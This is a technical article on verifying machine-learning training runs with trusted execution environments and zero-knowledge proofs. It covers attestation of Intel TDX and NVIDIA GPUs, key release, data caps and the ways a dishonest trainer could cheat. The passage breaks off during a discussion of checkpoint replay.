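# Trusted hardware as enforcer and zero-knowledge proofs as witness in verifiable machine-learning training

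## What must be verified about a training run, and the two tools for it

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model fits a body of data. Verifiable training is a set of techniques for giving outsiders evidence of which program ran, on which data, with which settings, and whether the finished weights are the result. This evidence has to come from the run itself, because the finished model is poor evidence on its own. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a study of how clients can audit training done by an outside provider, points out that neither a delivered model nor a plausible loss curve (the record of falling error during training) establishes that the provider followed the agreed procedure. An auditor also cannot reliably infer how a model was trained from its behaviour. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning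 for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) notes that statistical tests for whether a particular record was in the training data can neither confirm nor refute it with confidence.

Two technologies can verify a training run without exposing the data. Trusted execution environments are processor features that shield a program from the machine's owner and report which program is running. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic messages that show a computation was done correctly while keeping its inputs secret.

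A hospital might lend patient records to a company for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. It might require that only code it has approved can read the records, that medical items make up at most 5% of each epoch (a round of training, usually one pass through the data), and that the weights the company delivers come from that run, not from another run on a different mixture. Akgül and colleagues simulated such a 5% cap, with an auditor who accepted the run without seeing any raw examples.

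The company is the Trainer, which runs the training and wants others to believe its claims. An auditor acting for the hospital is the Verifier, who checks those claims without seeing the private data or the weights. The Trainer can gain by cheating. It could save computing time by skipping steps, using smaller batches or starting from a model that takes less computation, and training on extra medical items might improve its medical product. Xia and colleagues include all the compute-saving moves in their list of attacks, along with forging records and rewriting the training history afterward. The Trainer owns the machines and controls the operating system, disks and network, so an ordinary log from it is no more trustworthy than its own claims. The standard assumptions are that the Trainer cannot break the underlying cryptography and does not collude with the Verifier.

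The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it. The auditor in *ReplayAudit* repeats a sample of steps, but needs to inspect the model, its saved states and the training batches. That isn't possible here because the patient data is confidential and the company wants to keep its weights private.

### Five separate claims

The hospital's conditions break down into five claims, each of which a Trainer can violate while honouring the others.

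| Claim | What it means for the hospital | One way to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Code identity | Only the approved program read the records | Run a second program that copies them to another disk |
| Data used | Batches came from the agreed data, with medical items within the cap | Draw extra medical items, or add undeclared ones |
| Settings | The learning rate, batch size and number of steps were the declared ones | Cut the batch size to save money |
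| Arithmetic | Each change to the weights is the one that the data and settings require | Skip steps and invent the numbers |
| Link to the released weights | The delivered weights are the final weights of this run | Complete an honest run, then deliver a different model |

The last claim is easy to overlook because good evidence about a run seems like good evidence about the model. In federated learning, several data holders jointly train a model without pooling their data. Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024) found in *VerifiableFL* that existing systems for this have difficulty connecting hardware evidence about the training with claims about the resulting model.

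A single training step shows where the claims sit. The program takes a batch of examples and measures the model's error on them, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss, $g_t$ for the gradient, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update, and $\theta_{t+1}$ for the new weights. If one weight is 0.500, its gradient is 0.20 and the declared learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 0.480. A Trainer that secretly used 0.01 would get 0.498, and no one could tell from that number alone that the learning rate was not the declared one.

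The data claim concerns $B_t$, and the settings claim concerns $\eta_t$ and the other declared constants. The arithmetic claim is that the equation holds, and the link to the released weights concerns $\theta_T$, the weights after the last step $T$. Code identity does not appear in the formula. A program can satisfy the equation and also copy the patients' records, so checking the equation cannot establish which program read those records.

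Real training has more state than the formula shows. Both Xia et al. and Akgül et al. use AdamW, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into updates) that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. A check must cover these averages too. Xia et al. add the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data, because leaving any of them out can change the course of a run even when the visible weights look plausible. Both groups also use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the base model and trains small low-rank matrices added to it. The update rule then applies only to the added matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to check.

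### Fixing the data and the rules in advance

To compare a run with what the parties agreed, the Verifier needs a way to fix the data and settings without publishing them. The basic method is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same one. The Trainer can write the rules of the run into a manifest (data sources, sampling method, optimizer, settings, quotas) and publish its hash before training begins. If the Trainer later edits the learning rate in the manifest, the manifest will no longer match the published hash.

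If a large dataset had only a single hash, checking one record would mean hashing everything again. A Merkle tree avoids this. The Trainer hashes each record, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root. The root commits the Trainer to every record and its position. To show that a record is under the root, the Trainer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level and the Verifier recomputes the path up to the root. One of the training sets that Akgül and colleagues used has 200,000 instruction-response pairs, so a path needs at most 18 hashes. In their tree, each record's hash covers its text, source, licence, preprocessing code version and policy tags, so a Trainer that has published the root cannot later relabel a medical record as a general one.

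A commitment is a short value that fixes a larger piece of data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties it must have. It is binding if nobody can open it to a different value, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the value inside. A plain hash is binding but can fail to hide. Someone who suspects that a patient's record contains one of ten diagnoses can hash all ten versions and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a random value called a salt. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider adds a fresh 256-bit salt to the record of each step, which makes guessing infeasible.

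None of this verifies that the data is authentic or correctly tagged. Like earlier work on proofs of training, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the committed dataset's authenticity is established separately, through external authentication, trusted sources or additional proofs. The hospital is the natural party to authenticate its own records, which it can hash and sign before lending them. The cap also depends on accurate tags. If the company's own data contains medical text tagged "general" from the start, the count will miss it and the commitment will preserve the error.

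### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers isolation and remote attestation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). On an ordinary machine, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can inspect and alter any running program. Isolation prevents them from doing this to a protected program or virtual machine, which is called an enclave.

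Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what code trusted hardware has loaded. The hardware hashes the code and its initial configuration to produce a measurement, then signs the measurement with a key that the hardware controls and the manufacturer endorses. The signed message is called a quote. A Verifier who knows the hash of the approved program can compare it with the measurement in the quote.

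The size of the enclave matters for training. Intel's older SGX technology protects a single process, whereas Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with an unmodified operating system. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined TDX with an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own protections, to attest to the fine-tuning of language models. Companies already use TEEs widely for related purposes. *ZK-SR117* (2026), which proposes zero-knowledge proofs for supervising bank lending, concedes that TEEs are the dominant way in industry to prove compliance without revealing data.

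### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a message that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement involves public values $x$, which the prover and verifier both see, and private inputs $w$, which only the prover holds. In many practical systems, the prover first expresses the statement as an arithmetic circuit $C$, a fixed network of operations such as addition and multiplication (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*). The statement holds when $C(x, w) = 0$.

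In a proof of training, the public values are typically commitments to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights, plus the hash of the manifest. The private inputs are the records, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. The circuit contains the update rule, and the proof shows that there are private inputs that satisfy this rule and are consistent with all the public values.

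Four properties of a proof system matter here. Completeness means an honest Trainer can produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a false statement passes with at most a negligible, or some stated small, probability. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the private inputs beyond the truth of the statement. Succinctness means the proof is short and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues cite one system whose compressed proofs for large circuits are about 9 kilobytes long and take about 100 milliseconds to verify. Succinctness and zero knowledge are independent, though Allen and colleagues observe that blockchain developers often attach the label "ZK" to proofs that are short but hide nothing.

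Soundness must be strengthened so that a proof shows the prover has something, not just that it exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hash function SHA-256. It has fewer possible outputs than there are 257-bit inputs, so two such inputs must share an output, but this counting argument doesn't identify a colliding pair. Proving existence alone would also be inadequate for training, because datasets are much longer than hashes and practically any root would match some conceivable dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026), which builds proofs of training for a method based on decision trees, therefore requires knowledge soundness: whoever produces a valid proof must know a dataset that matches the commitment and a model that results from training on it. In most practical systems, this guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. Cryptographers strictly call such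 a proof an "argument", but "proof" is commonly used for both.

### Enforcer and witness

Akgül and colleagues propose using TEEs as "trustworthy enforcers" for data access and settings, and zero-knowledge proofs as "trustworthy witnesses" of the numerical computation. These terms come from their discussion of related work and describe a design stance rather than a theorem, but the two tools do differ in timing.

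An enforcer can block a forbidden act as it is being attempted. In an epoch of 10,000 items, for example, the cap allows 500 medical ones. The program inside the enclave counts medical items as it draws them. If a 501st is requested, the program does not load it and the training step does not run. An enforcer can restrict access to data in a similar way. If the hospital encrypts its records and releases the key only to an enclave with the approved measurement, any other program on the machine gets unreadable data.

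A proof does not prevent the Trainer from exceeding the cap. The Trainer can draw 800 medical items, finish the run and use the weights, but it cannot produce a valid proof that the run kept to the cap. The Verifier and anyone else who checks can then reject a claim that it did, although the training has already happened.

How much this matters depends on whether the harm can be undone. If the arithmetic was wrong, the hospital can usually reject the model and lose only some time, but rejection comes too late if an unapproved program has already read the records. This is the best reason to put an enforcer where data enters the run, and it holds even if proofs come to take little computation.

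Other work separates the enforcer and witness roles less strictly. In Akgül and colleagues' system, the proofs cover the quotas and settings as well as the arithmetic, and the TEE is optional. Russinovich and colleagues argue that an attestation can do the job of a proof, since it lets a remote party verify that a computation ran correctly without seeing its confidential data. They put the overhead of recent TEEs below 10%, and that of producing a zero-knowledge proof at several orders of magnitude above the computation itself. This difference may be a reason to divide the work between the two tools. A Verifier who asks for proofs of the arithmetic accepts the larger overhead to avoid relying on the hardware for it.

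The word "witness" has two meanings here. In cryptography, it means the secret material that a proof is about, in this case the records and gradients. In the division of labour between trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs, the witness is the proof itself, which provides public evidence. Akgül and colleagues use both senses, at one point describing activations and gradients as witness material that stays outside the enclave. "Private inputs" is a clearer name for the secret values and leaves "witness" for the proof.

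### What the Verifier has to trust

A Verifier who relies on a quote trusts the chip maker's design, manufacturing, supply chain and custody of the signing keys. Allen and colleagues note that the attestation protocol itself cannot rule out a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency to issue valid quotes for a fake enclave. The Verifier also depends on whoever guards the building. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an adversary who controls all the software on the host machine, but they exclude physical attacks on the hardware, as TEE designs commonly do. A third party guards the machines in a public cloud, but in the hospital's case the Trainer owns them and has a motive to attack the hardware it should protect.

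A zero-knowledge proof requires no trust in the Trainer's hardware. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a bit flipped by overheating or a cosmic ray. If nobody detects the fault, a TEE may sign a wrong result, whereas the faulty proof will fail to verify. The proof relies instead on cryptographic hardness (the assumption that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve) and on a circuit that correctly expresses the rule. If the circuit omits the weight decay declared in the manifest, a proof can pass for a run that also omitted it. The run is hidden by design, so the Verifier has to review the circuit beforehand, just as it has to review the program in an enclave.

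Deployed systems that use zero-knowledge proofs can contain mistakes. The cryptocurrency Zcash uses these proofs to show that secret transactions are valid. In May 2026 the researcher Taylor Hornby found a critical flaw in Orchard, a pool for private transactions that Zcash had operated since 2022. According to iProUP's *Qué riesgo corre la criptografía de tus cripto por la IA*, the flaw could have allowed someone to spend the same funds twice, although the developers found no evidence that anyone had.

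Both tools depend on hardness assumptions, attestation because a quote is a digital signature, and those assumptions are under more scrutiny than they were a year ago. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today, MeriTalk reported in *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Two days later, US agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The National Security Agency still urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum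 cryptography. It also warned that hardware roots of trust, the built-in components on which attestation depends, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Developers can replace proof systems faster because they are software, but Russinovich and colleagues caution that the quantum-resistant versions are less efficient and less mature.

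## How attestation shows which code is running

Attestation provides evidence for code identity, the claim that only the approved program read the hospital's records. On a machine that pairs Intel TDX with an NVIDIA GPU, the evidence builds up in stages, starting when a virtual machine launches and ending when the auditor decides to accept that evidence.

### From launch to quote

The Trainer's hypervisor starts the virtual machine, so the Trainer chooses what goes into it. TDX does not stop the Trainer from choosing dishonestly, but it records what was loaded. The recording is done by the TDX module, Intel software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot access. During launch, the module measures the virtual machine's initial contents and configuration (Intel, 2025, TDX module base specification) and produces a 384-bit launch measurement.

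This measurement may cover less than its name suggests. In the code of Oasis, a blockchain network that works with TDX quotes, it stands for the virtual firmware alone, the small program that begins the boot. Four run-time registers cover what follows. Three of them record the firmware's configuration, the operating-system loader, and the kernel with its start-up files. The fourth is free for the application, and Phala's *Attestation Fields*, the documentation of a company that hosts protected virtual machines, gives the rule for updating it:

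$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{SHA384}\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{SHA384}(\text{event})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the register's value, an event is the item to record, and $\|$ joins two strings. Because each new value depends on the old one, software can add entries but not remove them. The Verifier repeats the calculation from the list of events and compares the result with the register. In the Oasis arrangement, a Verifier who checked only the launch measurement would accept any operating system that the approved firmware would boot.

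To obtain evidence, software inside the virtual machine requests a report from the module. It can include 64 bytes of data in a field named REPORTDATA, enough for two 256-bit hashes. If it needs to cover more data, it can put the hash of a longer list in the field and send the list separately. PAL\*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, uses REPORTDATA for the requested operation, a challenge, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. A quote for a fine-tuning job then covers the model and dataset as well as the code.

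The processor authenticates the report with a message authentication code, a short tag that it computes from the report and a secret key. Nobody outside the machine holds that key, so an outsider cannot check the tag. Instead, the quoting enclave, a small Intel program under SGX protection on the same machine, verifies the tag and signs the report's contents with a key that Intel has certified. The signed result is the quote. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide, the service that hosts the quoting enclave can run directly in the host's operating system, which the Trainer controls. The Trainer can therefore block a report, but if it alters one, the tag no longer matches and the quoting enclave will not sign.

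### What the Verifier checks

The auditor's part begins before the quote exists. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and the program in the enclave puts it in REPORTDATA along with a public key that the program has just generated (or a hash of the two). When the quote arrives, the auditor makes four checks:

1. The signature is valid and its certificates lead back to Intel.
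2. The versions of the processor firmware and TDX module have no known flaws that the auditor considers disqualifying.
3. The nonce is the one the auditor sent, so the quote is not a recording from an earlier, honest launch.
4. The launch measurement and the run-time registers match the expected values.

Including the public key in REPORTDATA guards against a relay. If REPORTDATA held only the nonce, the Trainer could run the approved enclave on one machine, forward its quote to the auditor, and receive the records on another, unprotected machine. With the key in the quote, the hospital can encrypt whatever it sends so that only the attested enclave can read it.

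A regulator who examines the run months later cannot supply a nonce. In PAL\*M, whoever requests the job sends the nonce and passes the quote on to verifiers, so the nonce shows that the quote is fresh only to verifiers who trust the requester.

The firmware check needs judgement. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, sets out a common format for the results of checking a TDX machine and its GPUs together. Its sample result has an overall verdict of "affirming", but also gives the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories. An auditor who read only the verdict would miss both. The format also has a field for debug mode, which lets the host read the virtual machine's private memory, so a Verifier should reject any quote with debug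 mode on.

### Adding the GPU

A TDX quote covers the processor and the virtual machine, but most of the training arithmetic happens on the GPU, which needs separate evidence. The GPU is connected over PCIe, and the Trainer can monitor and tamper with that connection.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how an NVIDIA H100 produces this evidence. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. Software in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates, the last of which is NVIDIA's own. It replaces that last certificate with a stored copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate in the chain has been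 revoked. It then requests the GPU's report, which holds 64 measurement records, and compares them with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. NVIDIA also offers a service that performs these checks and returns a signed token. The token's fields, described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, include the driver version and whether the measurements matched.

Data must also be encrypted on its way to the GPU, because a valid attestation report does not protect it in transit. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and derive a separate key for each channel and direction, 44 keys in all on an H100. The virtual machine encrypts a batch and leaves it in memory that both sides can reach. The GPU then fetches the batch and decrypts it in its own protected memory.

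Both reports can be genuine even if they come from hardware that was never used together. If the approved software leaves the GPU check to the auditor, the Trainer could attach an unprotected GPU to the virtual machine and send the auditor a report from a confidential GPU in another rack. Each report would pass its checks, but the patient records would go to a GPU whose memory the Trainer could read.

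*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes TEE.fail, a physical attack that extracts Intel attestation keys. Goodin explains that NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the attackers could use a valid report from their own GPU to impersonate the one that was supposed to do the work.

One remedy is to nest the reports. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) presents a system in which the virtual machine first obtains the GPU's report, then embeds it, with details about the node, in the user-data field (REPORTDATA) of the TDX quote. Intel's signature on the quote then covers the GPU's report too. This shows that a particular virtual machine included a particular GPU report in its quote, but not that it sends its work to that GPU. Establishing that depends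 on the approved software making the check over its own encrypted session. Nesting also fails against an attacker with a stolen Intel key, who can write anything into REPORTDATA.

Kostal and colleagues' format has an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other. Its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and a Verifier has good reason to treat a missing value as "unknown". Even formal analysis can miss the problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, but their model treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single unit and omits the case where the host reassigns the GPU.

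### Where the expected measurements come from

The auditor's last check compares a measurement with an expected value. If the Trainer supplies that value without further explanation, a match shows only that the Trainer ran the image it named. That image could still copy every record to an unprotected disk, and the hash would not reveal this. Chutes' *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute* similarly complains that other providers run work inside a TEE but give customers no way to find out what the virtual machine contains.

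The most open solution is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible. Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, because compilers and packaging tools insert timestamps, folder names and other details that vary between machines. A reproducible build removes these differences, so the auditor can read the source, compile it, hash the result and get the expected measurement without relying on the Trainer. Phala's requirements for a full security audit include reproducible builds of the operating system as well as checking all the measurements.

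If a Trainer wants to keep its training code secret, a trusted authority can review the code privately, build the image and publish only the approved measurements. The Verifier in PAL\*M gets its reference values this way. It does not have to read the code, but it has to trust the authority's review and build. For the lower layers, the authority is the manufacturer (Intel for the TDX module and NVIDIA for the GPU).

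Lists of reference values can be incomplete. In Kostal and colleagues' sample result, the GPU's status is "affirming" although two of its components, the fuses and part of the firmware, had no reference value to match. Lists also go out of date. Every security patch changes the measurement, so whoever maintains the list must add the new value and withdraw the old one. If the old value stays on the list, the Trainer can start an earlier version with a known flaw and still pass.

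### What a launch measurement leaves out

Training programs are often Python scripts, which another program, the interpreter, reads and executes. If the approved image contains the interpreter but later loads the script from a disk, the launch measurement is the same whether the script trains a model or copies the records. Configuration files pose the same problem, because a single line can change the learning rate, point the program at a different dataset or allow remote logins.

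The simplest remedy is to put the script and its settings inside the measured image. Another is to hash them as they load and add the hashes to a run-time register. Phala does this with the file that lists an application's containers (packaged programs) and their settings. The method works only if that file identifies each container by its hash, because a name such as "trainer:latest" can later refer to different software. The method also relies on each piece of software to hash the next one before running it. A kernel under an attacker's control can load a program without recording it, although it cannot erase entries made before the attack.

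People can also change what runs after launch. Many companies manage their machines with Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a cluster. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and act there with full privileges. This does not change the launch measurement, which the module took earlier. If the Trainer's own staff administer the cluster, they have this power over the hospital's records.

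Measuring more code does not help against mistakes in the approved program. If the code that counts medical items skips every tenth one, the enclave will break the 5% cap and its quote will still pass every check. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that score grant proposals. Attestation can establish that the declared model and scoring rules processed an unaltered proposal, but separate audits and human reviewers are needed to judge whether the score was fair.

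### Measuring the application in EnclaveX

Schambach and colleagues designed EnclaveX to prevent administrators from accessing data in a virtual machine that has already passed attestation. It adds a module to the virtual machine's kernel and an attestation service that runs in its own TEE. The boot measurements cover the kernel module.

The user attests the service and gives it a policy that lists the allowed measurements. When the virtual machine boots, the kernel module requests the GPU's attestation, and the service receives the reports for the virtual machine and the GPU. If both satisfy the policy, the service issues the module a signing key. The module then hashes the training program as it runs, signs the hash to form a second, application-level quote, and sends this quote to the service. Only a program whose hash appears in the policy receives its settings and secrets, including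 the keys to the data. An administrator who enters the virtual machine later can start a different program, but that program gets no keys. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps so the administrator cannot copy the keys out of the approved program's memory.

A software module in the kernel signs the application-level quote, so the quote is only as reliable as that kernel. The version of EnclaveX that the group tested added no memory encryption within the virtual machine. The separation between the administrator and the program therefore depends on the kernel's own controls, and a flaw in the kernel could remove it. The hash must also cover the training script and its libraries, because a hash of the Python interpreter alone doesn't identify the application, either at launch or at run time.

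The extra step is fast. Over 100 rounds, attesting the virtual machine and an NVIDIA H200 took 1.16 seconds on average, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds, or about 1.3%. These timings come from a simplified set-up:

- The application did nothing except exit, so the figure leaves out the time to hash a real training program.
- The server was a pre-production model with a different Intel root key, and the group skipped the function that verifies its quote.
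- The group also skipped the GPU measurements that the verification software did not recognise.
- They installed the module's signing key by hand, whereas the attestation service would normally issue it.

This set-up did not exercise the full attestation chain, although the paper says its tests included verifying it. The result is therefore better evidence about speed than about security.

### What outsiders could establish about NVIDIA's GPU protections

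Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, studied NVIDIA's GPU protections because the company has published little about how they work. Two of the drivers are open source, but the firmware and most other relevant parts are closed. The group modified the open drivers to log their activity, replaced software libraries with altered versions to observe the closed parts indirectly, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

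One experiment imitated an attacker on the host trying to read the GPU's control registers. The group made about 4.2 million reads, once with the protections off and once with them on. With protections off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With them on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, still returned a value. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these registers do, and the group asked it to explain why they need to stay accessible.

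The group also identified six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU's control processor | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read the headers and change the queue positions, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but timing can reveal whether a transfer is large |
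| Reports of memory faults | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when a new fault arrives |
| Shared CPU–GPU address space | Most work is encrypted. The queue of the set-up channel is exposed, although its commands are signed |
| Erasure of GPU memory | The host can read the signed erase commands and tamper with the signal that erasure is complete |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

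None of the flaws in the first five rows directly exposes training data or weights. However, the CUDA path, the one the group could not inspect, carries the data, the weights and the programs that run on the GPU. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, but could not tell whether it encrypts everything it should. They call their account of how CUDA protects each kind of data "reasoned speculation". They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

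NVIDIA writes the GPU's closed firmware and also supplies the expected measurements that a GPU report is checked against. A match shows the hospital's auditor that the GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware unmodified, but the auditor has to trust NVIDIA about what that firmware does. The study covered only one H100 in each virtual machine, because the test system did not support several protected GPUs at once.

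### From one machine to a cluster

Large models are trained on many GPUs in many machines, which pool their gradients at each step. One unprotected machine could copy the weights or contribute gradients from undeclared data. The Verifier therefore needs evidence about every machine, including any that join later, and about the links between them.

Inside each machine, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Gu and colleagues report that when an H100 system assigns several GPUs to one virtual machine, it encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the processor but, for speed, not traffic among the GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic too. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs, including several H100s at once,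 in a single workflow. However, eight valid H100 reports do not mean that the traffic between the eight GPUs is protected.

The common format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA does not yet fill this gap. It assumes that the set of GPUs stays fixed after deployment and that the GPUs share no confidential data over links such as NVLink. Kostal and colleagues kept both assumptions in their July 2026 revision. Training a model across several GPUs usually breaks the second assumption at every step.

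Machines in a cluster are usually required to attest before they can connect to each other. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected Kubernetes clusters, gives each node a combined report on its processor and GPUs, has a service verify the report, and connects the nodes through encrypted channels that depend on attestation. If the approved program on every node refuses connections from unattested machines, the Verifier can rely on that program instead of examining each link. A cluster of 128 machines with eight GPUs each still produces 128 quotes and 1,024 GPU reports. A service can check them all, but then the Verifier has to check the service's attestation too. Each quote should also contain something specific to the run, such as the hash of the manifest. Otherwise, the Trainer could present reports from an honest cluster as evidence for a run that took place elsewhere.

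During a long run, machines fail and the Trainer replaces them. Kostal and colleagues note that their combined result describes the system only at the moment of collection, so any change of hardware requires a new attestation. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* repeats its checks throughout a node's life and requires each virtual machine to keep the same internet address. The fixed address makes it harder to copy an encrypted disk and start it elsewhere, but it is weak evidence when the Trainer also runs the network.

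Chantasantitam and colleagues expect that PAL\*M could extend to distributed training, with each node attesting to its own share of the data and the Verifier combining the hashes. They leave open how to verify so many reports and how to handle nodes that an attacker has corrupted.

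## How an enclave enforces rules on data and settings

The hospital can use a quote to control access to its records by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only when it receives the right quote. The Trainer then stores files it cannot read, and only the approved program can use them. That program can also reject records and settings that violate the manifest. These measures block different acts, but some acts still get past all of them.

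### From encrypted records to a released key

The hospital encrypts its records before they leave its premises, using a key that the Trainer does not have. The Trainer's staff can then copy or delete the files but cannot read them. Authenticated encryption also attaches a tag to each record, and only someone with the key can compute a valid one. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) describes an early system, CalTrain, for data owners who wanted to train a joint model but did not trust one another. Each owner attested the training enclave and then sent it a key. The enclave checked the tags before decrypting anything, which kept out altered records and records from anyone without a key. All work that needs readable data has to happen inside the enclave, so CalTrain had to move data augmentation (varying training examples to make them more diverse)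 there.

The next barrier is a key service, which checks the enclave's evidence against a policy. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes a commercial version. The customer keeps the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, and sets a release policy when creating it. An attestation service examines the hardware's evidence and issues a token that lists its findings. The key vault checks the token against the policy, according to Microsoft's instructions for confidential virtual machines. If the Trainer adds one line to the approved program to copy the records, the measurement changes and the vault does not release the key.

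A released key must cross the Trainer's network, so the vault encrypts it with the enclave's attested public key, as Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* specifies. The host can drop the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it. *C8s* also keeps decryption keys out of environment variables and the cluster's secret store, because the untrusted software that manages the cluster can read both.

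These barriers fail if the Trainer runs the key service on an ordinary server, because the Trainer could then take the key. The hospital can run the service itself, use a third party, or require the service to run in an enclave whose attestation the hospital can check. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an enclave-based service that Google uses to train models for its Android keyboard on data from people's phones. Each phone encrypts its data and ties it to an access policy, which contains the training program and the hashes of the binaries that will run it. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy appears in a public log, so the operator cannot collect data under one set of rules and process it under another. If several machines share the work, the main enclave checks each worker's measurements before delegating anything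 to it, so records do not reach an unapproved machine.

Publishing the policy also reveals the training program, which a company that wants to keep its training code secret may not accept. Google's system allows some private code, but only for steps that process each user's data separately.

### Checks inside the approved program

Once a program has the key, the hardware does not check what the program does with the records. In Google's system, the program's author is responsible for anonymising any result that leaves the enclave. The program can also load unencrypted parameters that the operator supplies at runtime. Auditors can read the code to see how it uses these parameters, but the policy does not fix their values. A Trainer could therefore supply an undeclared learning rate unless the program checks it.

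For the hospital's 5% cap, an approved program could make these checks:

1. Before requesting the key, it hashes the manifest and compares the result with the approved hash. If the Trainer has changed the batch size or learning rate, the run does not start.
2. It chooses the next record with a random-number generator whose seed the Trainer cannot pick. This stops the Trainer from steering the selection.
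3. It reads the record from disk and checks its Merkle path against the root in the manifest. A substituted or undeclared record does not enter the batch.
4. It reads the record's tag. If the item is medical and the count is already 500, the program discards it. Otherwise, it updates the count and adds the record to the batch.

If the Trainer could choose the seed, it could try thousands and keep the one that gave it the most useful selection. The hospital can prevent this by supplying a random number after the Trainer has committed to the dataset.

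The sampler can also satisfy the cap in a way the hospital may not have intended. If a fifth of the available records are medical, a program that follows these steps will reach the cap after about 2,500 items and train on no medical text for the other 7,500. The manifest could instead require the program to select 500 medical and 9,500 other items first, then shuffle them together.

Software beneath the training program can also enforce some rules. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Laminator* that Gramine, which runs ordinary applications inside SGX enclaves, lets a program open only the files that its configuration lists as "trusted" or "allowed". Gramine checks trusted files against hashes that form part of the enclave's measurement, but it does not check allowed files. An auditor should make sure that no settings file is merely "allowed", since the Trainer could edit such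 a file without changing the measurement.

### Restarts and the replay of old state

Long training runs often have to restart, and an enclave's memory does not survive a restart. The program therefore saves checkpoints to the Trainer's disk, containing the weights, the optimizer's averages, the position in the data and the count of medical items. Authenticated encryption prevents the Trainer from editing the count, but the Trainer can keep old checkpoints, and their authentication tags remain valid.

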